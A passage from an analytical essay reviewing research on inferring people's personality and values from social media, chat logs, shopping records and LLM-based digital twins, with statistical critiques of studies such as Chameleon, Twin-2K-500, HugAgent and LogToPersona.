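|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook likes (2013) | about 58,000 | Openness | 0.43 | 64% |
| | | Conscientiousness | 0.29 | 59% |
| Facebook likes (2015) | 86,220 | Big Five, average | 0.56 | 69% |
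| Phone use (2020) | 624 | Openness, conscientiousness, extraversion | about 0.3 to 0.4 | 60 to 63% |
| Spending (2019) | 2,193 | Big Five, average | 0.15 | 55% |
| | | Materialism | 0.33 | 61% |

Davide Azucar, Davide Marengo and Michele Settanni pooled the research on predicting personality from social media in 2018 and found average correlations ranging from 0.29 for agreeableness to 0.40 for extraversion. General-purpose language models can do nearly as well without special training. In 2024, Heinrich Peters and Sandra Matz gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 people's Facebook posts, and the models' estimates correlated with the Big Five at 0.29 on average. Joanne Hinds and Adam Joinson reviewed the field the same year, covering both computer predictions and human judgements. In *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026) cite that review for the point that it remains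 difficult to get a model trained in one domain to work in another.

### What does a correlation of 0.4 show?

A method that puts two people in the right order 63% of the time is useful to an advertiser with a million customers, but it is a weak basis for a conclusion about Maya.

Researchers in this field normally test a model on people whose answers weren't used to train it, which guards against the model memorising its training data. But these people use the same service in the same period as the people in the training data. A good result therefore shows that a rule learned from some users also holds for others, but not that it would still hold for any of them after a pay rise or a move abroad.

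In the 2013 data, one of the best signs of high intelligence was liking a page about curly fries. Presumably the page had spread among friends who happened to be intelligent, in which case liking it would stop predicting intelligence once other people discovered the page. Likes also revealed people's age and gender, which are related to personality scores, so a model can partly predict personality from what is typical of people of that age and gender.

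Predicting someone's questionnaire score is also not the same as predicting what they will do. Suppose a prediction from likes correlates at 0.4 with a trait questionnaire, and the questionnaire correlates at 0.3 with some behaviour in a new situation. If the likes are related to the behaviour only through the trait, the prediction will correlate with the behaviour at

0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12,

which gives a 54% chance of ranking two people correctly. The likes may contain other relevant information, or misleading information, so this is only a reasonable guess. Mathematically, the two known correlations are compatible with anything from −0.75 to 0.99, and the only way to find out is to observe the behaviour.

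Youyou and colleagues also tested their computer's judgements against outcomes beyond the questionnaire. The judgements predicted things such as drug use, political attitudes and health better than friends' judgements did. This is decent evidence that they capture something real about people, but most of these outcomes were further survey answers from the same volunteers, and nobody's situation had changed in the meantime.

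### Three Reddit posts per person

A better test would observe the same people in several settings. Harry and colleagues tried to do this with Chameleon, a dataset of 5,001 posts by 1,667 users of the discussion site Reddit. Each user contributed three posts, each from a different community, such as one about relationships or one about personal finance. The posts date from 2006 to 2016 and have a median length of 186 words.

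A language model, GPT-4o, filled in a questionnaire twice on behalf of each post's author. None of these users filled one in themselves. The model worked first from a program's counts of emotional and social words, and then from phrases it had picked out of the post as psychologically telling. Both versions produced scores on 26 scales, covering the Big Five, Schwartz's ten values, five aspects of motivation and six kinds of risk-taking.

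Harry and colleagues then calculated that differences between people accounted for 26% of the variation in scores with the first method and 28% with the second. They concluded that context shapes what people express two to three times as much as lasting differences between people do. These percentages also looked plausible, since studies that ask people several times a day how they are acting put the between-person share at 18 to 33%.

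Most of it comes from the arithmetic, though. Imagine that the users did not differ at all, so that every score was a random draw with a variance of 1. The average of three draws has a variance of 1/3, so the users' averages would still differ by luck. Comparing the variance of those averages directly with the variance within people gives

(1/3) / (1/3 + 1) = 25%.

The result depends on how many posts each person contributes. With *k* posts each, identical people would appear to have a between-person share of 1/(*k* + 1).

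| Posts per person | Apparent between-person share if people don't differ |
|---|---|
| 2 | 33% |
| 3 | 25% |
| 5 | 17% |
| 10 | 9% |

If the true share is *s*, three posts per person give an apparent share of

(1 + 2s) / (4 − s).

Working backwards, an apparent 26% corresponds to a true share of about 2%, and 28% to about 5%.

Harry and colleagues partly concede this. They acknowledge that sampling error in the averages inflates their estimate, call 26% a likely upper bound and describe their conclusion as conservative. They do not mention that people with nothing to distinguish them would have scored 25%. *Personas Are Not People*, a follow-up that uses the data to test simulated people, subtracts the expected sampling error. The between-person share then averages 1.3% across the Big Five, from −0.7% for neuroticism to 2.2% for conscientiousness. (A corrected estimate can fall below zero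 when the true value is close to it.)

The follow-up gives no corrected figures for the value scales. Applying the formula above to the original figures suggests about 5% on average, from 2% for tradition to 9% for universalism. These estimates are rough because they assume that Harry and colleagues calculated every scale the same way, and because the original figures combine the two scoring methods while the follow-up relies on the word counts.

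The original paper also argues that the low shares can't be mere noise, because they are so similar across 26 scales and two methods. But noise alone would give an expected share of 25% for every scale with either method, so it would produce similar figures too. With 1,667 users, I calculate that pure noise would put 95% of scales between about 23.4% and 26.6%.

Another of the paper's findings has the same weakness. Harry and colleagues sorted the posts into six psychological types and found that 94.7% of users had posts of at least two types. Shuffling the posts among users at random would have produced a figure of 97%, assuming the six types were equally common.

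### Does 1% mean that people have no dispositions?

Reading the corrected figure as proof that people have no lasting tendencies would be just as wrong. A between-person share compares lasting differences with all the variation in the scores, including scoring errors, and these scores contain a lot of error.

The evidence is in how badly the two methods agree. When both scored the same post on the same scale, their results correlated at only 0.06 on average, and at no more than 0.12 on any scale. If the two methods are equally good and make independent errors, this correlation is their reliability, so about 6% of the variation in scores reflects something real about the post. The observed between-person share would then be

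0.06 × the real between-person share.

If the real share is 18 to 33%, as in the studies of daily life, the expected figure is 1.1 to 2.0%, and the corrected estimate of 1.3% falls inside that range. People with ordinary dispositions could therefore produce these data. People with almost no dispositions could also produce them, if the reliability is higher than it looks because each method picks up a different real aspect of the post. We can't tell from this dataset which explanation is right.

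Harry and colleagues defend the scores by pointing out that, for the average post, the two methods' profiles across all 26 scales correlated at 0.71. But most of that agreement must come from features that nearly all the profiles share, such as low scores for gambling and high scores for concern about others.

The scores vary with the subject of a post. People posting in a forum for those considering suicide scored higher on neuroticism, and people posting in one about personal finance scored higher on security and achievement. The researchers treat this as a sign of validity, which it partly is. It is also a reason for caution when inferring values, because a person asking how to pay off a loan will write about financial security even if they normally care little about it.

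The data also include only one post per person in each community. A user who sounds anxious in one forum and confident in another may have a stable if-then signature, or may have written the anxious post on a bad day. Telling these apart would require several posts from each forum.

Longer records would make scores much more reliable. If stable differences between people account for 1.3% of the variance in single-post scores, averaging about 300 posts per person would raise reliability to 0.80. The Facebook studies also used many traces per person, which is one reason they could predict traits from acts as trivial as liking a page.

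### Values are harder to find

Gladstone and colleagues' result for materialism is perhaps the most encouraging for recovering values from logs, because materialism is close to being a value and bank records show what people buy. Even so, the correlation with a questionnaire was only 0.33. In 2019, Kyriaki Kalimeri and colleagues tried to predict a broader set of characteristics, including Schwartz's values, from the web browsing and phone use of more than 7,000 Americans. Their models predicted demographic characteristics well, but values and moral views noticeably less well.

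Text looks more promising, because people sometimes explain themselves in it. *EAVIT* (2025) presents a method for identifying the values expressed in a text and suggests applying it to what people write online, partly because few selfish people will admit on a questionnaire that they don't care about others. But to compare the method with a questionnaire, the researchers had GPT-4 play people with assigned questionnaire answers and write their opinions on 20 social topics. A simulated person with assigned values will express them more faithfully than most people express their own, so this tests reading comprehension more than value inference.

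### A month of conversations with a chatbot

In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) tried to recover people's values from chat logs. They asked 20 volunteers in their twenties to chat with Day, a bot running on Claude Sonnet 4, in at least eight sessions over several weeks. The bot's instructions were to behave like a curious friend and did not mention values. Participants sent it an average of 159 messages, on topics such as work, family, games and dinner.

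Participants also completed a 57-question version of Schwartz's questionnaire, which covers 19 narrower values with three questions each. A language model then read each person's conversations and answered the same questions as that person, on a six-point scale. Its answers exactly matched the person's 30% of the time and came within one point 64% of the time. Two people answering at random would match exactly 17% of the time and come within one point 44% of the time.

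Yun and colleagues also report an overall correlation of about 0.58 between the two sets of value scores, which they call moderate. Some of this correlation probably reflects priorities that most people share, so the results for separate values are a stricter test. The right-hand column below shows agreement beyond chance, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Large disagreements lower the score more than small ones.

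| Value | Within one point | Agreement beyond chance |
|---|---|---|
| Humility | 59% | 0.48 |
| Achievement | 79% | 0.41 |
| Stimulation | 62% | 0.37 |
| Tradition | 54% | 0.15 |
| A secure and stable society | 54% | 0.08 |
| Independent thinking | 75% | 0.01 |
| Average of all 19 values | 64% | 0.25 |

A model's answers can be close to participants' own without showing how participants differ. On independent thinking, three-quarters of the model's answers were within one point, but they were useless for telling which participants valued it more. Presumably nearly everyone said they valued it, and the model predicted that they would. Each row is based on only about 60 answers, so the order of the values could easily change in another sample.

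The model tended to overestimate how much people valued independence and to underestimate tradition. Its explanations, which participants could read, show some of the ways it went wrong:

- It sometimes took silence for indifference. One man had never mentioned national security to the bot, so the model gave it 2 out of 6 on his behalf. He had given it 5.
- It built on trivia. It rated another participant's interest in wealth at 2 instead of 5, partly because he had praised a cheap kebab.
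- It mistook a manner for a motive. A participant enjoyed provoking the bot to see how it would react, and the model inferred a wish for power over people (5, where he had said 2).

The first mistake would be hard to avoid with any log. Feeling safe may be why a person doesn't talk about safety. One participant said that if she kept talking about her job, the bot's impression of her would be about her job.

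### Did people recognise themselves?

Twenty participants compared two charts of their values, one based on their questionnaire and one that a model produced from their chats, without knowing which was which. Fifteen thought the questionnaire chart represented them better, and five preferred the model's.

The log may have been more accurate than the questionnaire in some of those five cases, though not necessarily all. One participant realised that she had misread some of the questions, and a Korean participant thought that she had followed a national habit of choosing answers near the middle. Another suspected that his conversations had revealed a wish to be rich that he hadn't admitted in the questionnaire.

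But people can also be persuaded to accept a description of themselves. The man who had given national security 5 out of 6 read the model's explanation that he never thought about it, and began to agree, saying, "Wait, this one is really true." His original answer may have been careless, or the explanation may have been persuasive. This weakens endorsement as a test of a recovered value, at least when people see the model's reasoning before giving their opinion, so it would be safer to ask for their opinion first.

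In another part of the study, language models answered questions as the participant would, and participants rated how much each answer sounded like them. On questions that participants had written themselves, answers based on a month of chats scored 4.8 out of 6, compared with 4.6 for answers based only on 19 numbers from the questionnaire and 3.7 for answers based on random values. The chats supplied personal details and a familiar way of speaking, which participants enjoyed, but raised the rating only slightly. The rating also combines an answer's style with its content.

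By the end, 13 of the 20 participants believed AI can understand human values, and 17 were worried about companies using such profiles. The study can't show whether the inferred values would last or predict anyone's behaviour in a new situation. Yun and colleagues don't claim it does, as they were mainly interested in how people perceive these systems.

### Different values for different people

Day met each participant in only one role, as a sort of pen friend. *Value Faces* examines whether people express different values to different people. Eighteen volunteers, most of them students, gave the researchers 79 message histories from their chats with friends, relatives, colleagues and groups. The researchers split each history into conversations at every gap of more than two hours, and a language model rated how strongly the volunteer expressed each of Schwartz's ten values in each conversation.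 The model could also answer that there was no evidence, which avoids some of the errors that occurred in the chatbot study when participants hadn't mentioned a value. The researchers averaged the ratings for each relationship, giving more weight to conversations that the model rated as revealing.

To test whether these profiles differ, they kept some conversations out of the averages and used only the value ratings to guess which relationship each came from. They were right 36.8% of the time, compared with 23.0% by chance, so the differences are real but far from sharp.

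Before seeing any results, the volunteers also said whether they showed more of a given value towards one person than towards another. When they had an opinion, it matched the system's inference 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers asked only about the largest statistically significant differences that the system found, so agreement on a typical difference would probably be lower.

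Neighbouring values in Schwartz's circle tended to appear in the same conversations (an average correlation of 0.26), and opposite ones tended not to (−0.17). This fits the theory, although the model's instructions to apply that theory may have produced some of the pattern.

The paper calls these "demonstrated values", meaning the values a person expresses in a particular relationship, and doesn't treat any of the profiles as the authentic one. A student may talk about achievement with her adviser because advisers ask about it, and her general priorities need not change when she messages her brother. But an employer who had only her work messages would see ambition every day for years, and could mistake it for what she cares about most.

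## Can a model built from someone's records predict them in a new situation?

An employer who mistakes a work habit for a value will discover the error only when the person has to act in a different setting. Researchers can run a similar test with a digital twin, which is a model of one person, usually a language model with that person's data in its prompt. They compare the twin's answers with what the person says or does next.

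Most digital twins are built from interviews or questionnaires, in which people can describe their own values. A log provides less direct evidence of values, so a model built from one would probably predict less well than these twins do. The twins predict answers to similar questions fairly well, but do much worse when the type of question or the circumstances change.

### Two hours of interview

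In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI voice interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. It asked for their life stories and their views on society, and followed up on their answers. A language model (Claude Opus 5.5 in the current version of the study) then received each transcript and answered survey questions as that person would.

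The table shows how often the model chose the person's answer to 150 questions from the General Social Survey, which covers subjects such as politics, religion and family. The benchmark is how consistently people answered the same questions two weeks apart. The last column scores each method on a scale from 0% (always guessing the most common answer) to 100% (matching people's own consistency).

| What the prediction used | Same answer as the person | Progress towards the person's own consistency |
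|---|---|---|
| The commonest answer in the sample | 59.3% | 0% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 5% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 50% |
| The person's other survey answers | 69.3% | 50% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 67% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

Other papers describe the result as a ratio of the model's accuracy to people's own consistency, but give different figures. *Personas Are Not People* gives 83%, while Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, give 85%. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, give 86% for interviews and surveys together. The differences are probably because Park and colleagues have revised and retitled their study since 2024. Their current figures work out at 87% for interviews and 92% for interviews with surveys. But the ratio makes any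 method look good, because always guessing the most common answer would score 75%.

The interviews clearly gave the model information about individuals that their age, sex and politics did not. The researchers also removed survey questions that overlapped with the interview, so the model couldn't just look up the answers. Even so, someone who has talked for two hours about their family and country has said a lot that is relevant to a survey on those subjects.

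The participants also played five economic games for real money, such as deciding how much of a sum to share with a stranger. These are a better test of values such as fairness, because being generous costs the participant money. The interviews and surveys didn't improve the model's predictions here. Its average error was 0.29 with them and 0.27 with demographics alone. People's own choices two weeks later differed from their first choices by an average of 0.21, so there was little room for improvement. The model's choices were also closer than people's to those that would earn the most money.

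### New questions for digital twins

Peng and colleagues, most of them at Columbia University, tested digital twins on a wider range of new questions. They started with Twin-2K-500, a public dataset in which about 2,000 Americans each answered more than 500 questions about their personality, reasoning, finances and background. They invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, including whether they would share a particular article or apply for a particular job. They then gave each person's twin all of that person's earlier answers and asked it the same new questions.

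| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| (Random answers) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Accuracy here is one minus the average error, with the error measured as a fraction of the answer scale. On a seven-point scale, the full twins were off by about 1.5 points on average, and a model given no information about individuals was off by 1.6. Most people's answers are fairly near the typical answer, so a model can score well without distinguishing one person from another.

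The correlation measures whether people whose twins gave higher answers also gave higher answers themselves. If answers follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.197 puts two people in the right order 56% of the time, compared with 55% for demographics alone. Some of this correlation may not reflect anything about the individual. A model given no personal data still had a correlation of 0.080, presumably because participants in some experiments saw different versions of a question and the model's answers varied with the version.

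Random variation in people's answers can't explain such a low correlation. Even if only half the variation in an answer were reliable, a perfect prediction of that half would correlate with the answer at about 0.71. A better explanation may be that the new questions were only loosely related to the old ones. The result is within the 0.1 to 0.3 range that Mischel found typical of correlations between single behaviours in different situations. The same inconsistency in people that psychologists found decades ago may therefore limit the twins' predictions, in which case a better language model would help only a little.

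Park and colleagues' simulations did much better on survey questions with ordered answers, where the simulated answers correlated with people's own at 0.64. Someone's view on one political question is a good guide to their view on another, but it is harder to predict from a personality questionnaire whether they will share a particular article.

Later models have produced broadly similar results. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, tested six models, including DeepSeek V4-Flash and Gemma 4, on held-back tasks from Twin-2K-500. Accuracy ranged from 67.8 to 72.0%. Most correlations for individual questions were below 0.30, and for about half the tasks they were no higher than chance could produce. Predictions also tended to be too low for people who gave high answers and too high for people who gave low ones, as happens when a model gives everyone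 a fairly typical answer.

The six models differed more in how well they reproduced well-known quirks of human judgement. DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced 11 of 16 quirks, while the others each reproduced between 5 and 7. In a scenario about accepting a vaccine, roughly 45% of people typically refuse, but the refusal rate was below 10% for each of the other five models.

A model can predict the average effect in a study correctly without predicting how individuals differ. If the twins' answers were shuffled among the participants, the averages would stay the same, but the answers would no longer give any information about the people they were assigned to. Wang and colleagues reconstructed 12 behavioural studies and found that twins could reproduce average effects while giving little information about who differed from the average. They then added a study of what members of one American party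 think the other party thinks of them, because a person's party should be directly relevant there. Newer models and richer data improved some of the results, but did not reliably reduce the number of real people researchers would need to ask.

### When the circumstances change

Testing a model on new questions doesn't necessarily test it in a new situation. Maya could answer a hundred unfamiliar questions about groceries while her income stayed the same. Li, Mo and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing a new situation in *HugAgent*, where they asked people how a change in circumstances would alter their views.

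The researchers interviewed people through a chatbot about healthcare, surveillance cameras or housing rules, and kept 54 participants after quality checks. In one task, a model read part of someone's interview and inferred what that person currently thought, for instance whether more accurate cameras would make them more or less favourable to surveillance. In the other, it predicted how a change would affect the person's opinion, for example if footage were kept for only two days and checked only after a problem. A prediction counted as correct if it was within two points on a ten-point scale, or one point on a five-point scale.

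| | Current beliefs | Beliefs after a change |
|---|---|---|
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 84.8% | 85.7% |
| GPT-4o, with the person's interview on the same topic | 74.7% | 63.1% |
| GPT-4o, with the same person's interview on another topic | 58.6% | 44.6% |

People were as consistent about the imagined changes as about their current beliefs, so there was something stable to predict. However, these benchmark figures come from only 13 people. GPT-4o was about 10 points below people's own consistency on current beliefs and 23 points below it on changes. The best models in the study came within 7 to 9 points on current beliefs, but they also did worse on changes.

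The bottom row is the most discouraging for predicting a person's views in one part of life from their values in another. If guesses and answers were spread evenly over the scale, random guesses would fall within the permitted distance 44% of the time on a ten-point scale and 52% on a five-point one. GPT-4o therefore seems to have learned almost nothing from someone's views on healthcare about how they would react to a change in, say, housing rules. Li and colleagues conclude that the models match related statements within a topic instead of following one person's way of reasoning. Another possible explanation is that people's views on the two topics are only weakly related. Researchers could test which explanation is right by asking a friend who knows only someone's views on healthcare to make the same predictions.

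Giving the models more interview material didn't reliably improve their predictions. It raised accuracy on current beliefs by up to 5.2 points, which could be due to chance, and raised or lowered accuracy in predicting changes by less than one point. The models, which included versions of GPT, Gemini, Llama and Qwen, are now old. The participants were also predicting their own reactions, and someone who says a two-day limit would reassure them may feel differently when a camera goes up outside their house.

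Zhang and Ma tested newer models on people's views, using a survey that questioned the same people repeatedly during the COVID-19 pandemic. They gave the models the date, the state of the pandemic or recent events. The models usually identified the period, but the information made almost no difference to their predictions. Accuracy stayed between 76.5 and 77.0% for DeepSeek V4-Flash, and between 78.4 and 78.8% for Gemma 4.

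### What browsing says about the browser

*Inverse Theory of Mind Modeling for Content Recommendation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used real behaviour logs from 46 people who had shopped on Amazon. Software recorded their clicks, searches and scrolling, about 275 actions per person. It also saved the pages, so the researchers could reconstruct which other products each shopper might have seen. Most logs lack this information, as in the earlier example of the overlooked peanuts.

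A language model (Claude Opus 4.6) considered each action alongside the rejected alternatives and suggested beliefs that could explain it. The researchers kept up to 50 varied beliefs per person. They then had the model write seven different personas, each of which could account for those beliefs, and consider whether the opposite personality would fit equally well.

Suppose Lena spends an hour comparing kettles. She may be anxious about making a mistake, or she may be a calm person who enjoys research. To predict a trait, Chen and colleagues combined the seven personas' scores with the average for the population:

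prediction = (Σ weight × persona's score + *a* × population average) / (Σ weight + *a*).

The number *a* is larger when the evidence is weaker. If one anxious persona scores 5, one calm persona scores 2, the population average is 3 and all weights are 1, the prediction for Lena's anxiety is (5 + 2 + 3)/3, or about 3.3. This is much better than using the anxious persona's score alone if her true score is 2, but worse if her true score is 5.

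The researchers compared the predictions with participants' ratings of themselves on the Big Five traits, from 1 to 5.

| Method | Average error | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| One persona, which fills in a questionnaire | 0.945 | −0.10 |
| One persona, from which the model estimates traits directly | 0.945 | −0.01 |
| Published population averages for everybody | 0.836 | none |
| Seven personas combined | 0.762 | +0.10 |
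| The average of these 46 people for everybody | 0.662 | none |

Settling on one interpretation of the log gave worse predictions than ignoring the log and assuming everyone was average. Chen and colleagues attribute this to stereotypes, such as assuming every careful shopper is an anxious introvert. They describe the single-persona predictions as systematically wrong, which is too strong, since correlations of −0.10 and −0.01 among 46 people could easily be chance. The size of the errors is better evidence that a confident guess about an ambiguous log does more harm than a cautious one.

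Combining the personas reduced the errors, but it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from considering several explanations rather than from moving everyone towards the population average. The correlation of +0.10 could also be due to chance, since its plausible range is −0.05 to +0.26. Giving every participant the group's average scores would have produced smaller errors than any of the personas did. So records of 275 actions and their alternatives revealed at most a little about how these people's personalities differed.

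The personas were better at predicting people's other shopping sessions. The researchers built personas for 27 people from 70% of each person's sessions, then used them to predict the product categories in the rest. For every person, one of the three top-ranked categories was correct, compared with 89% of people when the predictions were just the most popular categories.

A model given the inferred persona predicted the exact next action correctly 26% of the time, compared with 19% with no persona and 17% with a persona based on the person's own interview and questionnaires. An accurate description of a person may therefore be of little use for predicting their next click. The inferred persona may have had an unfair advantage, though. Chen and colleagues describe holding sessions back for the category test but not for this one, so some personas may have contained evidence from the sessions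 they were tested on. They also acknowledge that a persona written as a series of shopping episodes suits the task better than a list of traits.

Text that people wrote themselves was no easier to interpret. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave language models people's Facebook posts and had them answer a personality questionnaire as the person who wrote the posts. The models weren't consistently more accurate with the posts than without them, and longer extracts didn't steadily reduce the errors. The models, which included GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, are old, and the weak results may also reflect a lack of training. The Facebook studies of the 2010s fitted their models to thousands of other users' questionnaire answers, while these models had to rely on the associations they already made between writing and personality. In Park and colleagues'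 study, training on other participants' answers to the same questions raised the accuracy of a smaller model, Qwen3.5-27B, from 69.0% with interviews and surveys alone to 75.2%.

### Personas that stay close to the log

Choi and colleagues' method condensed an average of 291 actions, taken over two weeks by a user of the Korean company Naver's service, into 84 statements of intent and then about five personas. The personas helped predict what the user read on the service the following week. A program used each persona to rank about 44,000 documents, and for an average of 74% of a user's personas, the top 100 included something the user went on to read. The average was 64% for personas written by GPT-5.1 and 63% for those written by Claude 4.5, both without special training.

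A second language model judged how closely each description kept to the log, and the model writing the descriptions was trained on those judgements. In one of Choi and colleagues' examples, the model before training called a user a "practical homemaker and household manager", citing warehouse shopping, family trips and simple DIY. After training, it dropped two pieces of evidence and called the same user a "household shopper with frequent Costco use".

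The second description is less likely to be wrong, and personas of this kind were better at predicting what people would look at next. But it is much less like a value. If the local Costco closed, we could use the first description to guess what this person might do, but the second would be of little help. A description that never goes beyond the log can't be wrong about new situations, because it makes no claims about them. Recovering a value requires making a claim that could be wrong and then checking it against evidence from outside the log, which a judge with only the log cannot do.

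The researchers also created each set of personas from a single period and left open how to update them as people change, so their results don't show whether the homemaker would still look like one in the spring.

### Logs written from the answers

Real logs rarely come with a reliable account of the person, so some researchers invent both. In the LogToPersona benchmark, a language model (Gemma 4) wrote a persona, then a timeline of that person's day, and then a phone log based on both. Other models tried to reconstruct the persona from the log and scored up to 78.6 out of 100.

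This procedure can't test whether a log reveals what a real person is like, because the log was generated from the persona that the model is asked to recover. If the persona describes Maya as thrifty, the first model will write a day on which she compares prices, uses a voucher and checks her savings. A second model is likely to have learned similar associations between thrift and vouchers, so it can infer that she is thrifty. The score measures how well one model can recover a description from text that another model based on it. The procedure doesn't show whether real thrifty people behave like this, or whether people who use vouchers are merely short of money.

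The benchmark also excludes inconsistent cases. Alajrami and colleagues regenerated examples with contradictory attributes or implausible activities, and checked that each log agreed with its persona. But some real people act against their values, such as those who value their health and still buy cigarettes. The researchers acknowledge that invented logs may be more coherent, and closer to the persona, than real ones.

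Alajrami and colleagues found that deleting near-duplicate entries cut the logs by 61% on average and hardly affected the scores. This may be because the logs were invented. One visit to a savings app may be enough evidence when a model put it there to express the persona, but a real visit could be an accident, and an analyst needs the repeats to tell a habit from a passing impulse. They concede that repetition can be informative.

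The table arranges the main studies by what the model received and what it had to predict.

| Evidence about the person | More of the same kind | Something different |
|---|---|---|
| Interview | Survey answers: fairly good (Park and colleagues) | Games for money: no gain (Park and colleagues). Imagined changes: weaker (Li and colleagues) |
| Questionnaires | Held-back tasks: weak for individuals (Zhang and Ma) | New studies: weak for individuals (Peng and colleagues) |
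| Real log or posts | Later activity on the same service: useful (Choi and colleagues, Chen and colleagues) | Personality questionnaire: little or no signal (Chen and colleagues, Di Cursi and colleagues) |
| Invented log | The persona behind the log: good (Alajrami and colleagues) | Not possible, as the person doesn't exist |

None of these studies used a real log and then checked what the person did after their circumstances changed. The personality questionnaires in the third row are a different kind of measure, but they describe the same person in the same circumstances.

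### Must a fixed profile fail?

Tamunotonye Harry and Yuanyuan Feng argue in *Personas Are Not People* that many of these models have a limit that no amount of detail can remove, because they rely on a fixed persona, a profile or transcript that stays the same whatever the situation. For example, someone who distrusts the authorities may ignore a text message from the city about a flood but leave at once when a neighbour knocks on her door. A persona that includes her distrust suggests that she will ignore every official warning, while one that omits it suggests that she will act on any warning.

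The argument starts from the person-by-situation interaction, which Harry and Feng divide in two:

interaction = reaction typical of that type of person + the individual's own reaction.

Distrustful people in general may react badly to official messages, which is the first part. The second is whatever sets this woman apart from other distrustful people of her age and background. In a simulation with a fixed persona, the model's output depends only on the persona, the situation and random noise. Harry and Feng prove that the output can't correlate with the individual's own reactions, however good the model is, if two assumptions hold:

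- The persona contains no information about those reactions beyond the person's type and demographics.
- The situations in which we observe the person contain no such information either.

(The proof also requires that the persona doesn't depend on which situations come up, given the person's type and reactions.) The second assumption is reasonable when researchers assign situations at random, but doubtful for most logs, because people choose where they go. Someone who is unusually relaxed among gardeners may visit gardening forums for that reason.

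Harry and Feng also tested three designs with Claude Haiku 4.5. The first gave the model a fixed persona, and the second also mentioned the situation. The third gave the model an identity suited to each situation, such as a wary patient or someone focused on their own health, and instructed it to act on that identity.

For one test, they simulated the 1,667 Reddit users from the Chameleon dataset, each posting in up to three forums. For the other, they tried to reproduce a survey of 829 Black American adults about advertisements for a medical trial. Compared with another advertisement, one about managing blood pressure appealed less to people who trusted the health system, and to people who distrusted it, than to those in between. This gave six differences whose direction a simulation could predict, and guessing would get three right on average.

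| Design | Share of variation between people (real posts: 1%) | Correlation with individuals' own reactions | Directions right in the advertising survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed persona | 91% | 0.026 | 5 of 6 |
| Fixed persona, situation mentioned | 80% | 0.025 | 0 of 6 |
| Identity chosen for the situation | 29% | 0.004 | 2 of 6 |

The first column shows that fixed personas made the simulated people far too rigid, although errors in scoring the posts made the real figure of 1% too low. The third design came closer, but its figures for individual traits ranged from −25% to 59%, so it didn't really reproduce the right structure.

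The second column should have been the decisive test of the theory, but its results are inconclusive. The study could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.04 or more, so it can't show whether any of the designs captured a little of what was particular to each person. The new design was meant to add this, but it has not been shown to do it better than the old ones.

The results for the advertising survey are no clearer. The first two designs differed by a single sentence, yet one predicted the direction of five differences correctly and the other predicted none, so the five correct predictions were probably luck. Only three of the six real differences were statistically significant. The third design reproduced the finding that people with more trust liked the advertisements more, but the researchers had programmed it to make distrustful people act as wary patients more often.

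Harry and Feng chose Claude Haiku 4.5 because its training data end before the survey was published, whereas a later model might reproduce the results from its training data instead of predicting them. They recommend testing whether other models behave the same way. The proof doesn't depend on which model is used, so whether it applies to logs depends on the first assumption.

That assumption fails when a persona draws on someone's behaviour in several situations. Suppose an analyst used Maya's log to write that she buys the cheapest product 100% of the time in ordinary weeks, 50% after a pay rise and 60% when guests are coming. This is a fixed persona because the text never changes, but a model given this text and told that she had just had another pay rise could predict 50%. Combining her overall average with the usual effect of a pay rise would give 70%. The persona captures the interaction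 because it includes how she reacted to each situation.

Harry and Feng accept that such a persona would break their assumption. They add that if the persona and the situations leak only a little information about the person's own reactions, the model can track those reactions only a little:

|covariance| ≤ 4M² √((ε₁ + ε₂)/2).

*M* is the largest possible size of a reaction, and ε₁ and ε₂ are the amounts of information that the persona and the situations leak. This limit is too loose to rule out much. If *M* = 2 and the total leak is 0.005 nats, less than a hundredth of the information in one coin toss, the limit on the covariance is 0.8. But if real and simulated reactions both have a standard deviation of 0.5, their covariance can't exceed 0.25 even when they match perfectly. Guaranteeing a correlation below 0.1 would require a leak of no more than about five millionths of a nat. An interview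 in which someone describes how they act at work, at home and with the police could easily leak more than that.

The proof therefore doesn't rule out learning a person's reactions from a log that covers enough kinds of situation and records which kind each entry comes from. It applies best to profiles with little detail, such as a list of demographic facts and traits. A log from a single kind of situation isn't much better than such a profile, because it doesn't show how the person changes in other kinds of situation.

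## What data would value inference need instead?

A shop could log Maya's ordinary weeks for the rest of her life without learning how she spends in other kinds of week, or why she buys what she does. To infer her values, an analyst would need other data, and the kind needed depends on what is wrong with the log.

| Weakness of the log | Mistake it can cause | Data that would help |
|---|---|---|
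| It covers one kind of situation | Maya looks thriftier than Omar and Lena everywhere | Records from many kinds of situation |
| Her circumstances never change | A low income looks like thrift | Records from before and after a change in pay, prices or layout |
| It omits the context | A dinner for guests looks like a new taste for luxury | What she saw and believed, who was there, and how she understood the situation |
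| It contains only choices | A habit she regrets looks like something she values | Reasons, later judgements, well-chosen questions, response times and friends' reports |

### More situations or more records?

Lee Cronbach and his colleagues worked out how to compare these options in the 1960s and 1970s, in what they called generalizability theory. Suppose researchers observe everyone in the same *s* situations, drawn at random from all those that interest them, and *n* times in each. As a measure of people's general tendencies, the averages have

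reliability = P / (P + PS/s + E/(s n)).

*P* is the variance due to lasting general differences between people, *PS* is the variance due to the person-by-situation interaction, and *E* is the error variance. Adding occasions shrinks only the *E* term, while adding situations shrinks both the *PS* and *E* terms. The table uses invented values of 0.20 for *P*, 0.30 for *PS* and 0.50 for *E*.

| Situations | Records in each | Total records | Reliability |
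|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 0.71 |
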